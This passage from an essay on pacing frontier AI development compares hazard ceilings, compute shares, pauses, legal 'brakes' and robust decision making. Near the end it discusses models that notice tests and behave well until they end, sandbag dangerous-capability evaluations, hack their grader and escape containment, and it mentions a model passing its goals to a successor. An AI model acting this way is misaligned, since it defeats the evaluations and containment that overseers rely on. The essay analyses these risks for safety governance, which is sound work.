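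One policy that can keep them starts with a year of only safety research, during which the lab's computing power quadruples. The lab can then follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Gan calls this "learn-then-replay". The table compares versions of it, with productivity measured against the central case.

| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Chance of catastrophe | Five-year service value lost |
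|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 | 8% at productivity 0.69, 2% at 1 | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then share spare computing power with customers | 1 | 8% at productivity 1 | 4.1% |

In the second row, customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services, but they get nothing for the first two years because the lab serves nobody until month 30. A company that sells AI might not survive that delay. The last row shows the value of measuring how productive safety research is. A regulator who could rule out productivity below the central case would need to take less than a third as much from customers.

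A monthly limit can allow more risk than it seems to. The ceiling in this scenario is a combined hazard of about 0.049 a month for three companies. If they stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, H would be about 1.48 and the chance of catastrophe 77 percent, slightly worse than at full speed. The policies in the table do much better because they stay well below the ceiling for most of the period.

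The 75 percent, the 18 months, the number of companies and the year of lead are judgments from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan infers the productivity of safety research from another of the Project's judgments, that regulation could cut the 75 percent to about 40. Gan chose several other inputs for illustration, including how fast computing power grows and how much of the danger comes from running a model rather than from building the next one. Surveys of AI researchers give much lower median risks, of 5 to 10 percent. Gan also assumes that labs obey, that somebody can measure the hazard, and that the danger ends once the final milestone is reached. The model is better evidence about how a ceiling and a deadline interact than about how much danger either would remove.

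### The pacing plans of 2026

The AI Futures Project proposed a ceiling of this kind in August 2026, as the last and most ambitious of four rules. The project suggests starting with the simplest rule and using only one of the middle two.

| Rule | Example | How it could change with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pause capability gains | All computing power serves customers | The pause ends once a better rule is ready |
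| Set minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Officials change the shares as they measure capabilities |
| Restrict the models that do AI research | Only models at least nine months old | Officials can change the required age |
| Cap the risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | Assessors update their estimates, and officials change the cap |

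The 25 percent is for published research because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. A company that has to publish its results gains little by cheating, since its competitors can use them too.

The Project prefers the risk cap, if someone can run it well. Under the cap, a company that caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor could withdraw that model and switch to a safer design, instead of slowing everything down equally. But the Project expects companies to press assessors to call their AI safe, and worries that a hostile government could use the risk estimates to punish a company it disliked. Limiting computing power is a cruder approach, but computing power is easier to measure than risk and leaves less room for dispute.

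Another weakness of minimum shares is that they fix the pace regardless of the danger, whereas a ceiling adjusts the pace to keep the danger fixed. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieved nothing, the minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because dangerous models would be in use for longer.

One percent a month is also a loose limit by ordinary standards. Three companies, each at the cap for 18 months, would reach an H of 0.54, which means a 42 percent chance of catastrophe. The Project points out that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It defends the one percent limit only as an example of what one country might manage without losing its lead.

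Amodei's plan has three steps, which needn't come strictly in order. In the first, companies give outside evaluators employee-level access. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. In the third, democratic governments try to reach a deal with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. That step should produce evidence, but it doesn't slow anyone down. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over the internet, so by his own estimate there is little time to negotiate the other two steps.

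### Fast first, then test

Developers could also reserve their caution for the most important system. In the testing model of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but haven't launched it. The risk that launching it would kill everyone starts at 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and Bostrom treats all seven values as equally likely. Safety work gradually lowers this risk. Developers run a test each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, and the chance that the system fails the test equals the current risk.

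The average danger is 50 percent at the start and 40 percent by the first test. Passing that test lowers the estimate to 24 percent, and failing it raises the estimate to 64 percent. If the system also passes a second test after another round of safety work, the estimate falls to 13 percent. The tests are still fairly weak, though they spot extremely dangerous systems much more easily. A system with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone passes nine times in ten, and one with a 20 percent chance passes eight times in ten, so it would take many tests to tell them apart.

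Under the best policy in this model, developers launch early after a run of passes and keep working after failures, instead of fixing a launch date in advance. They usually launch within a year or two unless the system was very dangerous to begin with. But the results depend on the seven starting values, and choosing them raises the same problem as choosing whether to count ten futures or eleven. Without the values of 95 and 99 percent, the average danger would start at 31 percent instead of 50.

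Bostrom would pause at this stage because he expects safety research to go fastest then. He also thinks a pause is safer if the leading developer pauses alone and uses up its lead, because the pause then ends naturally when a competitor catches up. Like Aschenbrenner, he worries that pausing too early would make people less willing to pause again.

### The case for slowing down sooner

A late pause works only if a dangerous system stays contained while people test it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident reached external targets, so developers can't assume a system will stay contained.

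Gan's scenario also favors an earlier pause. A year of extra safety research at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start does better. Late in the period, the existing models are so dangerous that pausing while they keep running is also a serious risk. Bostrom's argument still has some force. If stronger models made safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learned early on became useless, the best time to pause would be month 9. But the chance of catastrophe would then be 27 percent, only slightly lower than the 30 percent for an immediate pause.

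The "start" in Gan's scenario is when AI fully automates software engineering. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project staff's median guesses for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. So the scenario supports pausing earlier than Bostrom would, but it doesn't show that a pause should begin today. Some of the Project's staff think aggressive pacing now would clearly be good, while others think it would be neutral or only weakly good. They all want to try a moderate version immediately, so that companies and officials learn how to do it.

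The Project adds that slowing down early might even widen America's lead. US companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so if they go at full speed, China could steal very capable systems soon after they exist. This is plausible, but only if companies use the extra time to improve their security.

### Building the brakes

A trial run is one way to prepare for a pause without committing to one. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes a strong case for developing the ability to slow AI down. Carlsmith says that if someone admits there are realistic cases in which humanity survives only by slowing AI down, but still opposes having any way to do so, their plan in those cases is to die.

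He wants us to have the option of restraining AI development, but he doesn't conclude that we should use it now. As people learn more, they may find that every available kind of restraint would do more harm than good, even if considerable danger remains. He would legally bar companies from proceeding with a dangerous system until a neutral third party had certified its safety case, a detailed argument that the system is safe, like those we expect for nuclear power and commercial flight.

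People who worry more about holding back innovation can support much of this. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the ability to regulate it well if that proves necessary, and that some policies reduce risk without meaningfully slowing progress. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues respond to the AI workers' letter about pacing by proposing "low-regret" measures, meaning ones that a government would be glad to have taken even if it never needed to slow AI down.

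Building brakes can make sense even if nobody is certain to use them. In the running example, when p was equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.5, developers who learned p in advance and paused only after bad news averaged 85.1 points, 10.6 more than if they had proceeded regardless. Brakes are therefore worth 10.6 points if the government is certain to use them after bad news, and still worth about 1 point if there is only a one in ten chance that it would.

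Pausing immediately was worth 82.9, so relying on the brakes is better only if the government is at least 79 percent likely to use them after bad news. A person can therefore reasonably support building the brakes and still think it foolish to depend on them.

The brakes have their own dangers. A government might use them when p is 0.01, which loses about 4.5 points, or forget to release them. International brakes could also concentrate power. A government can reduce but not remove the last danger by preparing to inspect data centers before it takes the power to close them.

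### Testing a plan against many futures

The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises governments, has spent more than twenty years developing a method called robust decision making. Analysts start with a plan instead of a forecast. They run it through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time, and record the cases where it does badly. They look for a simple description of those cases, revise the plan to deal with them, and run it again. People who disagree about how likely a drought is may still agree on what to do if one begins.

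In the 2000s, RAND analysts worked with a water agency in Southern California and found that its long-term plan was most likely to fail if the climate became drier, imported water ran short and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency's managers could then watch for those signs and keep extra measures ready.

A crude version with the running example compares pausing and proceeding across a large number of evenly spaced combinations of p, from 0.01 to 0.5, and r, from 0.5 to 1.2. Pausing beats proceeding in about 40 percent of them. That figure depends on how the combinations are spaced, so it isn't the probability that a pause is right. The pattern of losses is more useful. Pausing always loses if p is below about 0.095 or r is above about 0.95, and these two conditions account for almost four fifths of its losses. A better plan might therefore be to start a pause only when tests suggest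 that p is above 0.1, and to end it if a careless rival starts to catch up.

Like minimax regret, the method usually scores a plan by how far it falls short of the best alternative, but analysts look at the whole pattern of failures instead of only the largest. This makes it less sensitive to the ends of the range, which decided many of the earlier comparisons.

It needs a model that can turn assumptions into outcomes. Hydrologists largely agree on how water moves through a river basin, but people who expect AI to spread like electricity disagree about how AI will develop with people who expect it to improve itself within a few years. Analysts could model both views and look for plans that do tolerably well in each, but they would still miss any kind of failure nobody had thought to include.

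### When the signal fails

Every rule that adjusts to evidence depends on someone noticing the evidence and acting on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, must evaluate models before release. CAISI can't block a release, and if it misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. The requirement is therefore effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to finish on time. Making developers wait for the result would avoid this problem, but a slow agency could then delay harmless models.

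Vague definitions also make thresholds easy to ignore. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, but four years later, according to the Institute, a reportable "critical" incident still has no settled definition. The AI Futures Project's main milestone is the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Companies could argue for a long time about whether they have reached it. The Project concedes that by the time everyone agrees they have, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones.

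The time-consistency of Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit only partly answers this. Their regulator never wants to abandon the limit because her goals never change, but elections replace real regulators with people who have different goals.

The evidence may also come too late. In Gan's full-speed scenario, three quarters of the accumulated hazard falls in the last 3 of the 18 months. The world has about a 71 percent chance of getting through the first 15 months without a catastrophe, but if it does, it faces a 65 percent chance of one in the last 3. Fifteen months without a catastrophe would reassure many people, but it shouldn't. After about month 17, even a pause devoted to safety research raises the chance of catastrophe, so a government that spent a year and a half discussing the first milestone would have missed its chance to reduce the risk by pausing.

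For this reason, the AI Futures Project wants assessors to estimate future danger instead of waiting for accidents. That seems right, but these estimates are forecasts, so they bring back much of the disagreement about p that people hoped to avoid by waiting for evidence.

Tests could help if they were trustworthy. Frontier models now often remark in their reasoning that they may be in a test, and a dangerous model that recognizes a test could behave well until it ends. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack into the system that was grading them. Companies might also cheat by training models to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and having AI systems review the company's research. A model that hides its abilities on its own may be harder to catch, because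 there would be no record of anyone training it to do so.

Suppose half of the failures in Bostrom's testing model turn into passes because the system recognizes the test. A pass on the first test then lowers the estimated danger from 40 percent to 34, rather than 24. A fail still raises it to 64, because this kind of deception produces false passes but no false fails. Regulators should therefore take a failed test much more seriously than a passed one, which makes starting a pause easier to justify than ending it. If officials will restart development only after models pass, they need tests that a dangerous model can't recognize. Otherwise they will have to restart on weak evidence or extend the pause far beyond what they planned.
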